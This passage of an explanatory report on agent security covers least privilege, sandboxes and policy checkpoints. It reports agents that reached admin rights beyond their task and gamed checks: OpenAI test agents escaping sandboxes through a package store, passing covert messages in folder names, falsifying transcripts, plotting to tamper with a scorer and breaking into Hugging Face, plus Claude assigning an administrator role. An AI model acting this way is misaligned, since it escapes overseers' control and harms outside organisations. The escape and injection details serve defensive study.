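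Administrators can prevent privilege escalation by storing permissions where agents have no write access and by denying agents the right to create identities. They can also set separate hard limits, which no later grant can exceed, on the rights an agent can use and the roles it can assign to anyone.

Some tasks briefly need extra rights. With temporary elevation, an agent starts with few rights, requests another for a particular action and loses it afterwards. Microsoft's *User Roles and Permissions* describes a similar process for an agent that maintains cloud systems. The agent drafts a fix that it can't carry out alone, and an administrator approves it. The agent then runs the fix under its own identity or on a user's behalf.

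A credential broker is a program outside the agent's sandbox that holds a credential and adds it to the agent's requests, so the agent never sees it. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's reasoning that credentials which never enter the sandbox can't be stolen from it. However, the agent can still use the broker to make any request the credential allows.

The billing case, in which Claude tried to assign an administrator's role instead of a read-only one, shows how much these controls differ.

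| Control | Would it have stopped the request? |
|---|---|
| Ceiling on the roles Claude can assign | Yes, if it allowed only read-only billing roles |
| Ceiling on the rights Claude can use | Yes, if it excluded assigning roles |
| Ban on agents editing their own permissions | Only if Claude was assigning the role to itself |
| Ban on agents creating identities | Only if Claude had to create an identity to receive the role |
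| Temporary elevation | Only if the approver noticed which role Claude had chosen |
| Credential broker | No, unless it also checked the content of the request |
| Short-lived token | No, because one call was enough |

Anthropic doesn't report who was to receive the role, so the two bans might have made no difference. Barring Claude from assigning any roles would have prevented the mistake, but it would also have kept Claude from doing the task. Limiting which roles it can assign fits this case best, if the service offers a narrow enough role. Cloudflare, for example, has separate "Billing Read" and "Billing Edit" permissions for its tokens. Temporary elevation looks less dependable because users rarely reject Claude's permission prompts.

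### Five levels of least privilege

A company can limit an agent in other ways besides narrowing a token's scope. Surapani and colleagues apply least privilege at five levels, which the table illustrates with Maya's request.

| Level | What it limits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tool inventory | The tools the agent can see | It has invoice search and ticket creation but no refund tool |
| Invocation | Whether the current step needs a tool | It can't create tickets until it has found an unpaid invoice |
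| Argument | The object, recipient, amount or content of a call | It can search only last month's invoices |
| Data | How much of a result returns to the model | It sees invoice numbers and amounts but not bank details |
| Delegation | The rights a sub-agent receives | The sub-agent gets only `invoices:read` |

A scope such as `invoices:read` limits which operations an agent can perform and which permissions a sub-agent can inherit. It doesn't determine whether a given step needs an invoice, which invoice the agent opens, or how much of it the model reads. The harness or the service has to check those separately, for example with fixed rules that inspect each call.

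Surapani and colleagues trace the difficulty to a gap between permission and intent. A request such as "triage these tickets" gives only a goal, and the model chooses the operations. A standard scope such as `files.read` doesn't specify which documents the task concerns, who may receive them, how many times the agent may read them, or when the task ends. A newer OAuth extension, Rich Authorization Requests, lets a token carry structured details about a particular transaction, but a person or program still has to derive those details from the plain-language request.

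PAuth, one system the survey covers, tries to derive permissions automatically by dividing a request into parts and working out what each part needs. The divisions can be ambiguous, and a manipulated prompt may include more than the user intended. Surapani and colleagues conclude that the large cloud providers' access controls can establish that an agent may call a service, but not that a particular call belongs to a particular user's task.

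Expiry times have the same weakness. A token can remain valid after the task ends or expire halfway through it. Asking users for approval more often would help with tokens that stay valid too long, but Surapani and colleagues warn that frequent requests tire users and encourage them to choose "remember my approval".

### Coarse scopes and misused rights

Even someone who knows which permissions a task needs may be unable to grant only those. According to Surapani and colleagues, permanent keys usually cover a whole account or one of its access points. Services with more detailed controls may still group many actions together. In Anthropic's administration settings, a custom role gives permission either to view or to manage an area such as billing, so a person who needs to change one billing setting gets the right to change all of them.

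Fine-grained permissions are also easy to get wrong. AWS warns that the pattern `*File`, which administrators might use to grant access to file operations, also matches `UpdateUserProfile`, because "Profile" ends in "file". AWS recommends listing each action by name instead.

In *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After 'Guessing Instead Of Verifying'*, Ticong responds to data loss at PocketOS by recommending tokens with narrow permissions. If a service doesn't offer such tokens, a company can put its own gateway in front of it. The gateway keeps the broad key and accepts only a few kinds of request. This works only if the agent has no other route to the service.

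The hardest problem is an agent that misuses a permission it needs. Muruaga tested this by assuming that an attacker already controlled the model. After the agent's first legitimate tool call, the test inserted the attacker's call directly, so the model had no chance to refuse it. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and personal tasks, Muruaga's system cut the success rate of data theft from 75–100% to zero in all four areas. Theft usually requires both reading the data and sending it out, and the system can prohibit that combination.

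Harm that takes only one permitted action was harder to stop. Checking each action against the declared task cut the success rate from 38.6% to 4.0% for destructive attacks and from 90.5% to 12.1% for attacks that manipulated data or settings. The protection lowered the agents' performance on legitimate tasks by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and 13.9 in another. These results come from one researcher's tests of his own system, so others still need to confirm them.

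Muruaga's system doesn't check the full content of every call. If Maya's agent had to pay a supplier, it would need permission to make payments. A false account number in an invoice could still send the money to a thief, just as a false ID gave an attacker access to the homeowner's front door.

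## Do sandboxes hold, and how quickly were the failures noticed?

A credential limits what a service will let an agent do, while a sandbox limits what the agent can reach. Each can make up for weaknesses in the other. A credential with broad access to a payment service does little harm inside a sandbox that can't connect to that service, and an agent that escapes its sandbox does less damage if it finds no credentials outside.

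### What a sandbox restricts

A sandbox usually restricts an agent in four ways. It gives the agent its own set of files, such as a copy of one code repository, and hides the rest of the machine. It also stops the agent from inspecting or interrupting other programs, limits which network addresses it can contact, and keeps passwords and tokens where it can't read them. A gap in one restriction can undo another. For example, an agent that can read every file but can't contact anyone is unable to leak those files until somebody opens the network.

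Containers are a common, lightweight way to build a sandbox. A container is a group of ordinary programs that the kernel, the core of the operating system, separates from everything else on the machine. All the containers on a machine share that kernel, so a single kernel flaw can let an agent escape its container and get into the others. A virtual machine isolates an agent more strongly because it has its own kernel and runs on simulated hardware. An agent that takes over this kernel still has to break the software that simulates the hardware, and there are usually fewer ways to attack it. Virtual machines need more memory than containers and start more slowly, although stripped-down versions called micro VMs reduce both memory use and startup time.

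An outbound allow-list names the addresses an agent may contact, and a firewall blocks the rest. If the firewall sits outside the sandbox, it can keep working after an agent has taken over its container or virtual machine. But the firewall only controls where a request goes, so if a permitted site accepts uploads or forwards requests, the agent can use that site to send out data or reach sites that aren't on the list.

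A series of failures at OpenAI in July 2026 shows how these layers work together. According to OpenAI's technical report, an agent in a cybersecurity test gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox on 9 July. Network controls then blocked its attempt to reach the internet, but it got out through a service that OpenAI had provided for installing software.

### Trusted software outside the sandbox

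That service was Artifactory, a package store made by JFrog. OpenAI ran its own copy so that agents could install software without contacting the internet. Artifactory itself had to go online to fetch packages, so it had network access that the agents lacked. Agents exploited flaws in Artifactory to make it fetch other addresses for them, which made it a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler.

Any program that acts on an agent's output is therefore part of the sandbox's boundary, even if it runs on another machine. Examples include a build server that compiles the agent's code and a service that opens the agent's files to create previews. If such a program has wider access than the agent and the agent can mislead it, the agent effectively has that access too.

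Shared services can also break the separation between agents. OpenAI gave many agents the same Artifactory credential, and the agents used Artifactory's storage to leave each other messages. After OpenAI removed the shared credential, agents found they could write messages in folder names. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that this took only the permissions needed to install packages. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI let them study the incident on its premises for six days.

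### From missing files to an attack on Hugging Face

On 8 May, an agent on a routine training task had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, but it had no internet access. It tried and failed to get online through Artifactory, but discovered that it could write a file there. Four days later, an agent on another routine training task needed a protein database that it couldn't reach, so it left a note in Artifactory: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and added their own. By 26 May, agents were reaching the internet through Artifactory, partly by using what they had learned from the notes.

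In late June, agents taking a test called ExploitGym gained administrator rights over Artifactory. Each ExploitGym task requires an agent to develop a working attack on software with a known vulnerability. The agent proves success by retrieving a "flag", a piece of data that the target's defences protect. Some of the 898 tasks may be impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

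OpenAI took Artifactory offline on 5 July after heavy agent activity crashed it. Engineers rebuilt it, blocked the flaws they knew about and resumed cyber tests on 7 July. Early on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuilt service came online, agents were on the internet again through another flaw they had found.

Wijk and colleagues report that within hours of setting up a new message board, the agents had worked out how to compute the flag for any task. But the agents believed that the automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. As far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI had no such check, so the agents could have cheated successfully with the flags they had. Instead, they organised joint projects to deceive or tamper with the scorer. The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, grew out of one of these projects.

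The two reports differ on the agents' motive. OpenAI says the agents wanted to find solutions online, while Wijk and colleagues conclude they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. Wijk and colleagues also found that agents joined the attack even though they recognised it was outside their assigned tasks.

On 10 July, an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them to the message board. The next day, an agent uploaded a dataset that caused Hugging Face's processing service to reveal some of its secrets. The service, like Artifactory, was trusted software acting on an agent's output. Agents were soon running commands on Hugging Face's machines. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling one small part of the system to administering several groups of machines.

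Excess rights made this much worse. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) summarises the company's investigation, which found that a setup error had given a shared account full administrative control over several groups of machines. One stolen credential for that account gave the agents the same control. Agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's data-processing workers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no effect on its customers' models or published packages. Shivam's *How OpenAI's rogue AI broke into Hugging Face* reports that the customer content agents accessed was test solutions in five datasets.

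About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never intended to release, but GPT-5.6 Sol agents also took part. These counts are approximate. Wijk and colleagues say their data is missing a small fraction of the activity, and that there was so much to analyze that they had to delegate much of the work to AI agents that were often unreliable.

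### Who noticed first

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the detection to a system that uses a language model to sort security alerts and connect related ones. The company's staff cut the attackers' network access on 13 July. They then closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the stolen credentials and reported the attack to law enforcement. When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it didn't know whose agents were responsible.

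OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. Accounts differ on whether OpenAI discovered its role on 19 or 20 July, because it detected a problem with its agents on the first date and linked it to Hugging Face on the second. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a monitoring tool detected unusual activity linked to Artifactory. Responders traced it to ExploitGym but had no reason to connect it with Hugging Face. On 20 July, they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored and asked the company to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while responding to the attack. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on an OpenAI conference talk, gives the same two dates.

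The alert on 19 July was for agents attacking OpenAI's own systems, not for the Hugging Face attack, which had ended six days earlier. Some agents exploited a publicly known flaw in the Linux kernel to get from Artifactory's container to the machine underneath, the container weakness described above. Others, in a separate run using a different model, found material from the earlier attacks in Artifactory's storage and used it to create new administrator credentials. Nobody at OpenAI had noticed the earlier breach, and it was still giving agents access.

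| Incident | Start | First noticed | Noticed by | Containment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents take control of Artifactory | 26 June | 27 June | OpenAI's monitoring tool | 5 July, when OpenAI took it offline |
| Agents get online again and prepare their attack | 8 July | 20 July, when OpenAI made the link | OpenAI and Hugging Face, by comparing credentials | 19–20 July, when OpenAI stopped and blocked the tests |
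| Agents break into Hugging Face | 11 July | By 13 July | Hugging Face's alert system | 13 July, when Hugging Face cut their access |
| Agents gain wide control of OpenAI's research systems | 19 July | 19 July, 12:03 UTC | OpenAI's monitoring tool | From 17:37 UTC that day |
| AISI's agents act outside their tests' scope | July | During the runs | An alert during testing | Within an hour of the alert |

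OpenAI took longer to shut down the models themselves. It reported on 23 July that it had stopped all work involving the research model's family, but found another version still running and shut it down on 29 July.

### Broken, misconfigured and open sandboxes

The agents at OpenAI broke out of their sandbox by exploiting flaws, several of them previously unknown. A company can't patch an unknown flaw, so it needs further layers of defense that hold when one fails. After the incident, OpenAI required micro VMs for all work in the affected environment. It also put high-risk work behind two separate layers of network controls and removed Artifactory from that environment.

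The four Anthropic incidents described earlier, including breaches of three real organisations, came from misconfigured sandboxes. No agent had to break anything to get online, so stronger virtual machines wouldn't have helped. A simple check before each test might have helped, such as a program that tries to reach an outside address from inside the sandbox and cancels the test if it connects. Anadolu Agency reported that the affected tests dated back to April. Anthropic disclosed the three breaches on 30 July, so up to about three months passed before the public learned of them.

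AISI deliberately gave agents open internet access in its July tests, so their 19 out-of-scope actions crossed no technical barrier. An allow-list could have prevented the actions aimed at addresses outside the test, but it would also have removed that open access. AISI relied instead on detecting problems quickly. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, OpenAI has said that this incident was separate from its own.

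OpenAI also deliberately left some openings in its environment. Some training runs had web access through a controlled cache. On 26 May, agents used this access to build a relay on Hugging Face's public hosting service, through which they could reach other sites.

### What the delays show

OpenAI's monitoring produced useful warnings well before the attack. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and instances of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, an alert led responders to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run, and OpenAI didn't take Artifactory offline until eight days later. Even then, the leaders responsible for incident response didn't realise how significant the communication between agents was. Axios' *OpenAI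 saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

The decision on 27 June might have been different under a rule that agents crossing a boundary must be stopped until someone has explained the crossing. Another monitor would probably not have changed the decision. OpenAI now plans such rules, along with tools that could end a test if nobody answers an alert.

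Hugging Face had a similar problem. Several of its security systems raised signals during the attack, but noze says no one gave them a high enough priority or connected them in time. The agents also sent their traffic through well-known public services, and filters that judge a site by its reputation tend to trust these. Most of the break-in took place over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that serious alerts reach a responder within minutes on any day.

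Even a prompt human response can be too slow. On 19 July, OpenAI's responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after the alert. In that time, agents read 956 secrets from OpenAI's cloud systems, including credentials belonging to the monitoring tool. Three minutes before the shutdown began, an agent completed its assigned ExploitGym task in the intended way.

Responders' own tools can also slow them down. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the models' safety filters blocked requests that contained real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, an openly available model that it could run on its own machines, and reconstructed the attack in hours, a task it says would normally take days. The reconstruction covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, as quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier,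 2026).

Monitoring also needs records that agents can't alter. Agents in the ExploitGym runs tried to make their transcripts show different commands from the ones they had run. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained successful falsifications, all small. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately receive. The two findings may concern different copies of the logs, but this isn't clear from either report. In *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, Satter, Seetharaman and Cai cite one person who said that monitoring systems had been disconnected in some earlier tests. OpenAI told them their article contained "several inaccuracies" but didn't specify any.

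OpenAI says its current monitoring, which reads models' written reasoning as well as their actions, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible because the agents discussed their plans openly. But OpenAI designed the system knowing what had happened, and the alert on 27 June also reached people.

### How often models leave their sandboxes

These failures happened in tests that deliberately ran without the usual safeguards, so they may be weak evidence about the products customers use. OpenAI has some support for this from preliminary experiments, in which it repeated the ExploitGym tasks with models given the harness and standing instructions from Codex, its coding agent. The models' tendency to attack systems outside the task could fall to less than 1% of its previous level. OpenAI also found that a second model, which reviews risky actions in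 Codex, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI tested.

This is a good reason not to apply the incident's rates to ordinary customers. It doesn't make the sandbox stronger, though, because Codex's instructions only reduce how often a model tries to get out. The problem also started long before the July tests, with a spreadsheet and a missing protein file. Some agents earned rewards in training for getting around obstacles in this way, and OpenAI found that such probing became more common over one of the research model's training runs. The agents also got through the defences of Hugging Face, a company that was operating normally and not running a test.

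The available figures show only roughly how often agents cross these boundaries. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July experiments. If that means at least 20,000, at most about 6% used the message board and at most about 3.5% joined the attack. Agents acted out of scope in about 8% of AISI's runs, but those agents had no sandbox to escape.

Neither figure shows how often a lone agent would break out of a well-built sandbox. The OpenAI agents didn't act independently, because one agent's discovery could help hundreds of others. OpenAI also found that agents could be more likely to join the message board and the attack when their tasks were harder and they spent longer reasoning. A sandbox that holds during short, solvable tasks may therefore fail when an agent is stuck for hours.

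## Can fixed rules checked before every action stop escalation?

A credential may let an agent assign cloud roles, and a sandbox may let it reach the cloud provider, but neither necessarily controls which role the agent assigns for a particular request. A checkpoint in the harness can control this by comparing every tool call with a policy before the call runs, then allowing it, blocking it or asking a person. Ordinary code makes the comparison, so the same call under the same policy always gets the same result, whatever text has influenced the model.

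Surapani and colleagues relate this to complete mediation, the principle that a system should check every access attempt as it happens instead of relying on a broad credential issued at the start. Like a gateway, a checkpoint works only if the agent has no other route to the tool.

### One policy and two calls

Suppose a user asks an agent to give a reporting team read-only access to billing. A policy for this request could look like this:

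```
forbid  assign_role  if role = "administrator"
allow   assign_role  if role = "billing_reader" and member = "reporting_team"
ask     assign_role  if role = "billing_editor" and member = "reporting_team"
block   everything else
```

The checkpoint reads the rules from the top and applies the first one that matches. If the agent tries to assign `billing_reader` to the reporting team, the first rule doesn't match but the second does, so the call runs. If the agent tries to assign `administrator`, the first rule matches and the checkpoint blocks the call. The harness can then return an error explaining why, and the agent can try again with a narrower role.

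The last line alone would have blocked the administrator role, but the first line protects against a later mistake, such as somebody adding a rule below it that lets the agent assign any role. The policy has to check the role as well as the tool, because both calls use `assign_role`.

This policy checks only the contents of a call, so it can't detect when an acceptable-looking value came from an attacker, as the false ID did in the front-door test. Surapani and colleagues argue that a checkpoint should account for both the authority the agent has been given and the source of the information behind the call.

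### Letting a model update the policy

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a checkpoint with rules much like these. The checkpoint applies forbid rules before allow rules and blocks any call that no rule allows. A rule can require each argument to equal an exact value, fall within a range or match a text pattern.

A policy that never changes would often stop legitimate work. In one example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. At first, the agent only needs permission to find that email. The email asks the agent to summarize the user's recent messages and post the summary to the user's Slack account, so the agent also needs permission to read other emails and post to Slack. Progent uses a language model to write the first policy from the user's request and propose changes as the agent learns more.

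That model could also be fooled. One of the recent emails contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox to an outsider, and the model might add permission to send email. Progent therefore compares each proposed policy P′ with the current policy P. If A(P) is the set of all tool calls that P allows, Progent applies the change automatically only when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

It checks this with a solver, a program that works out whether any values can satisfy a set of logical conditions. The solver looks for a call that the new policy would allow and the old one would block. A change that limits Slack posts to the user's own account passes. A change that adds permission to send email needs approval from a person or from settings chosen in advance, so the agent's permissions can only shrink between approvals.

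### Tracking where information came from

Prompt Flow Integrity (PFI), the system by Kim and colleagues, divides the work between two agents. A trusted agent has the user's full access and reads the user's request and data from trusted sources. PFI replaces data from all other sources with labels such as `#DATA1`. The trusted agent doesn't read the original text behind a label, but it can pass the label to a tool, which receives that text.

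If the trusted agent needs a conference date from a web page, it sends the page's label to an untrusted agent and specifies the answer's format. The untrusted agent, which has few or no permissions, reads the page and returns its answer as a label too. An instruction hidden in the page therefore reaches only an agent that can do little with it.

This doesn't stop an attacker from supplying false information, such as a phishing link that the trusted agent emails to a colleague without reading. PFI uses two fixed rules for such cases. It alerts the user when labelled data is about to enter a privileged tool call or the final answer, and when the trusted agent is about to treat outside text as instructions, for example to follow an installation guide. The alert shows the text, its source and its intended use, and the user decides whether to continue.

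Ji and colleagues keep track of information in a different way. Their system, SEAgent, labels each tool by what it acts on, whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive it is, whether its output is trustworthy and whether that output is personal. Agents and databases get simpler labels. While the agents work on a request, SEAgent draws a graph with an arrow for each transfer of information between users, agents, tools and databases. Before a tool call runs, it searches the graph for forbidden paths. One of its rules, in simplified form, is:

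```
deny  agent A → anything → tool B
if    A is unverified and B has more than low sensitivity
```

In the smart-home case, the path runs from the search agent through the lock agent to the tool that opens the door. SEAgent blocks the call because the search agent is unverified and the tool is highly sensitive, even though the lock agent is trustworthy.

Another rule blocks paths from unverified outside information to tools that make moderately or highly sensitive changes. It can also stop legitimate work. In the front-door test, if the homeowner had labelled guests' messages as unverified, SEAgent would block both the attacker's false ID and the daughter's real one. PFI would show the homeowner the ID and ask him, which helps only if he can recognise it.

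SEAgent allows any call that no rule forbids, whereas Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. A missing rule therefore tends to let harmful calls through in SEAgent and block legitimate ones in Progent. SEAgent can also ask the user about a path, and choosing "always allow this pattern" creates a permanent exception that overrides the original rule.

### Hiding tools until the agent needs them

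A checkpoint evaluates a tool call after the model has chosen it. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) proposes removing risky tools from the model's options at each step. An agent summarising an email, for example, does not need a tool that sends or deletes email.

Their method, risk-aware causal gating, keeps a set s_t of facts established by step t. Each tool i has a set R_i of facts it needs in order to run, and a set α_i of authorisations. The method can show the model a tool with medium or high risk only if

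R_i ⊆ s_t and α_i ⊆ s_t

The tool must also be on the best path to the user's goal. For example, the agent may not be able to send an email until the recipient has been confirmed.

The method scores each possible path by adding up its steps and a penalty for risk:

score = Σ c_i + λ Σ risk_i

Here c_i is the cost of a step, which is 1 in the experiments, and λ reflects how strongly the operator wants to avoid risk. The risk value is 0 for a low-risk tool, 1 for a medium-risk tool and 4 for a high-risk tool. With the default λ of 2, deleting a file in one step scores 1 + 2 × 4 = 9, while a path of three low-risk steps to the same goal scores 3. The method chooses the path with the lower score, which here is the three-step path.

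Iyer and Babu tested this with seven models on RiskGate, a benchmark they built. The method exposed no high-risk tools without authorisation, and injected instructions caused none of the high-risk calls they were written to trigger. The agents could still complete tasks that required authorisation. The protection failed when injected text could itself set a fact such as "recipient confirmed", so authorisations must come only from trusted checks or the user. The harness must also reject calls to hidden tools, because a model may guess a tool's name.

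### What the evaluations measured

The table compares unprotected agents with agents that used Progent, PFI or SEAgent. A dash means that the main results give no figure.

| System and benchmark | Attack success | Task success | False blocks or alerts | Change in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progent, AgentDojo | 39.9% → 1.0% | About the same | – | – |
| Progent, ASB | 70.3% → 3.9% | About the same | – | – |
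| PFI, extended AgentDojo | 81.4% → 0% | 81.4% → 61.9% | 1.49 alerts per task | +63% |
| PFI, extended AgentBench OS | 100% → 0% | 89.5% → 68.4% | 1.05 alerts per task | +215% |
| SEAgent, InjecAgent | 7–80% → 0%, depending on the attack | – | – | – |
| SEAgent, AgentDojo | 39.1% → 0% | – | – | – |
| SEAgent, API-Bank, one tool | – | 70.3% → 74.7% | 0% | −17% |
| SEAgent, API-Bank, two tools | – | 79.3% → 71.3% | 0% | +7% |
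| SEAgent, API-Bank, three or more tools | – | 63.4% → 67.9% | 5.1% | −18% |

Progent's main results don't test its solver, because Shi and colleagues simulated a careless user by automatically approving every proposed change, whatever the solver found. The 1.0% attack success rate therefore shows how well GPT-4o wrote the policies. The rate was 2.5% when they kept the first policy fixed, and zero when a security-conscious person reviewed the first policy and every expansion of it. Only 6% of proposed changes were expansions, so such reviews may be manageable, although that share comes from benchmark tasks.

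The remaining attacks on ASB mostly used harmful tools with names and descriptions similar to legitimate ones. Shi and colleagues think a person who didn't know which tools to trust would also struggle to identify them. They excluded two AgentDojo attacks that steer the agent towards a different legitimate hotel. The task permits booking a hotel, so Progent has no rule to block it.

Kim and colleagues reported no successful attacks against PFI, but they counted an attack as stopped whenever PFI alerted the user, since the user might refuse. They acknowledge that people may lack the expertise to judge an alert or may approve it for convenience, and users of Anthropic's coding agent do accept most of its permission prompts.

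Kim and colleagues also say that PFI has no false positives, which they define as alerts raised when no untrusted data is entering a privileged action. An alert about emailing a harmless news summary counts as correct under this definition, but it still interrupts the user. PFI did raise 64% fewer alerts on AgentDojo than a system that asks the user about every call.

PFI lost about 20 percentage points of task success on both benchmarks. Kim and colleagues examined 108 tasks that an unprotected agent completed but PFI didn't. In about three-quarters of them, the model had mishandled the labels or the questions it sent to the untrusted agent. Better training might recover some of this loss.

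SEAgent's attack and task results come from different benchmarks, so they don't show how often the rules that stopped every attack on AgentDojo would also block legitimate work there. The evidence for its defence against untrusted agents comes only from the smart-home case. Ji and colleagues also ran two larger multi-agent scenarios, but left out the labels and rules, so those results can't show whether the rules interfere with legitimate work.

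Ji and colleagues also report that IsolateGPT, a rival defence that gives each tool its own isolated model, reduces task success by up to 34%. The 34% figure appears to be the gap between IsolateGPT and SEAgent on two-tool tasks, where IsolateGPT scored 37.3% and SEAgent 71.3%. The unprotected agent scored 79.3%, which is 42 percentage points higher than IsolateGPT. IsolateGPT also wrongly flagged 18.3% of these tasks as attacks.

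SEAgent did less well with its memory module, which carries selected information from one request to the next. On two-tool tasks it scored 50.0%, against 74.4% for the unprotected agent. Across all tasks it averaged 68.3% against 73.0%, a difference Ji and colleagues consider modest. The module also raised the time for one-tool tasks from 1.8 to 5.8 seconds. Checking the rules added less than 0.006 seconds on average in the multi-agent tests.

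IsolateGPT's results show how much a score depends on the attacks in the test. Ji and colleagues found that 0.8% of attacks on it succeeded on AgentDojo. Kim and colleagues built their own version of IsolateGPT, extended AgentDojo with attacks that plant false information instead of instructions, and found successful attacks on 72% of tasks. Their benchmarks were small. The alert counts imply 97 tasks for AgentDojo and 19 for AgentBench OS, so one AgentBench OS task changes a score by about five percentage points.

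### When nobody is attacking

SEAgent assumes that only hostile input makes agents escalate, but overeager agents escalate without it. The table shows how each design would handle Claude's attempt to assign an administrator's role in the billing case, assuming the request came directly from the user and no outside text influenced it.

| Design | Likely result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Progent | Blocked, if the policy limits the role | It blocks calls that no rule allows |
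| PFI | Allowed without an alert | The call contains no untrusted data |
| SEAgent's four standard rules | Allowed | The path from user to agent to tool is not forbidden |
| Risk-aware causal gating | Allowed, once the role tool is visible | It doesn't check arguments |

Systems that look for an attacker's influence can't detect escalation that an agent starts on its own. Progent has an advantage in these cases because its rules apply to the action itself, whatever the agent's reason for taking it, but Shi and colleagues tested it only against attacks.

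Ji and colleagues describe their rules as a base that users can extend. SEAgent's rule language can test arguments, so an administrator could add the forbid rule from the billing policy. Ji and colleagues built the standard rules around labels because attackers can manipulate arguments, but with an overeager agent, the argument may be the only sign that anything is wrong.

### Who writes the rules

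An argument rule only helps if somebody anticipates the mistake. Progent's model could misread the request, especially an ambiguous one, and write a first policy that lets the agent assign any role. The solver wouldn't detect the error, because it only compares later policies with earlier ones and has no independent record of what the user wanted.

As safeguards, Shi and colleagues let a person review the first policy and let an organisation write permanent rules that no task policy can override. A permanent ban on assigning administrator roles would have stopped the billing mistake even if the model's policy had allowed the assignment. In their tests, attacks succeeded less than 5% of the time with every policy-writing model. Attackers who tried to influence the policy updates directly succeeded only slightly more often.

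Labels need the same care. Ji and colleagues had a language model label the tools and had people correct the labels. SEAgent's only two false blocks on API-Bank came from the label on Wikipedia. The agent looked something up there and then tried to register an appointment or record health data, and SEAgent blocked the second step because it treated Wikipedia as unverified. Ji and colleagues say a real deployment could label Wikipedia as trusted. But anyone can edit Wikipedia, so this would remove the false blocks by accepting the risk the rule was meant to prevent.

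Kim and colleagues suggest sharing the work through something like a phone's app store, where developers would declare policies for their tools and experts would review them. Iyer and Babu had two people assign risk levels and used the higher level when the two disagreed. Iyer and Babu note that a tool that is safe alone can be dangerous in combination with others, which a single risk level doesn't capture.

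Surapani and colleagues list how to limit an agent's combined actions among the main unsolved problems in agent authorisation. A rule that lets an agent read one customer's record may also let it read 10,000 records one at a time. SEAgent's graph can detect a forbidden path between two tools, but its standard rules don't count how often the agent uses a permitted tool.

### Protections built into coding agents

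Most people who use coding agents depend on whatever protections come with the product. In *HarnessSecurity-Bench*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) checked 40 coding-agent harnesses for ten security mechanisms, 400 cases in all. They confirmed that the mechanism was present in 205 cases and absent in 83, and couldn't settle the other 112. In 109 of the 205 cases where it was present, users had to switch it on themselves. They couldn't settle 53% of cases for closed-source products, compared with 16% for open-source ones.

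They then tested nine mechanisms in six harnesses, including Claude Code, Codex CLI and GitHub Copilot. They ran 2,500 trials on 23 coding tasks, all with the same model, GLM-5.2. They planted misleading material in places such as code repositories and tool descriptions. In one task, maintenance notes presented emptying a job queue as a necessary part of a repair. Automated checks measured the legitimate work and the harmful effects separately, and the percentages below are shares of those checks.

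| Setting switched on | Attack success | Change in task success |
|---|---|---|
| Network isolation | 57.1% → 0.8% | −24.5 points |
| Read-only mode | 8.3% → 0.8% | −34.0 points |
| List of permitted commands | Down 48.1 points | −1.5 points |
| List of forbidden commands | Down 40.4 points | +5.2 points |
| Limits on file locations | Down 48.1 points | +0.3 points |
| Permissions for MCP tools | Down 28.1 points | +0.5 points |
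| Treating the project as untrusted | 75.3% → 40.3% | −20.0 points |
| Automatic approval | 29.2% → 95.6% | +18.3 points |

Each mechanism had its own two to four tasks, so small differences between rows mean little. The clearer pattern is that network isolation and read-only mode stopped nearly all attacks but also removed abilities that the tasks needed. Of the 162 task checks lost under network isolation, 161 required network access.

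Narrower rules did much less damage to legitimate work. Some improved it, because a successful attack can spoil the result the user asked for. For example, when forbidden commands were blocked, fewer of the agents' reports contained secret signing keys that the planted instructions had told them to copy.

The narrower rules also let many attacks through. Treating projects as untrusted reduced task success only because Gemini CLI refused to start in them. The other four harnesses in that comparison kept 100% task success, but attack success was still 50.4%. Zhu and colleagues found cases where an agent could still carry out an unauthorised operation through a different permitted tool or command. For instance, a ban on one delete command has little effect if the agent can write and run a script that deletes the same files. They recommend that developers test these alternative routes as well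 as the command a rule names.

Automatic approval is the only setting in the table that removes a check. It increased attack success in all six harnesses, but its effect on task success varied. Gemini CLI gained only 2.3 points, and Claude Code lost 0.8. When automatic approval was off, a second language model reviewed the agent's permission requests, so the 29.2% attack rate reflects that model's decisions, not human users'.

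## Should a person or a model approve risky actions?

Fixed rules can't settle every tool call, so a policy often has to refer some calls to an approver, as the `ask` line in the billing policy does. At the start of 2026, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex both relied on the user to decide these calls. Each has since added a second model that can approve or block actions in the user's place.

### The case for asking a person

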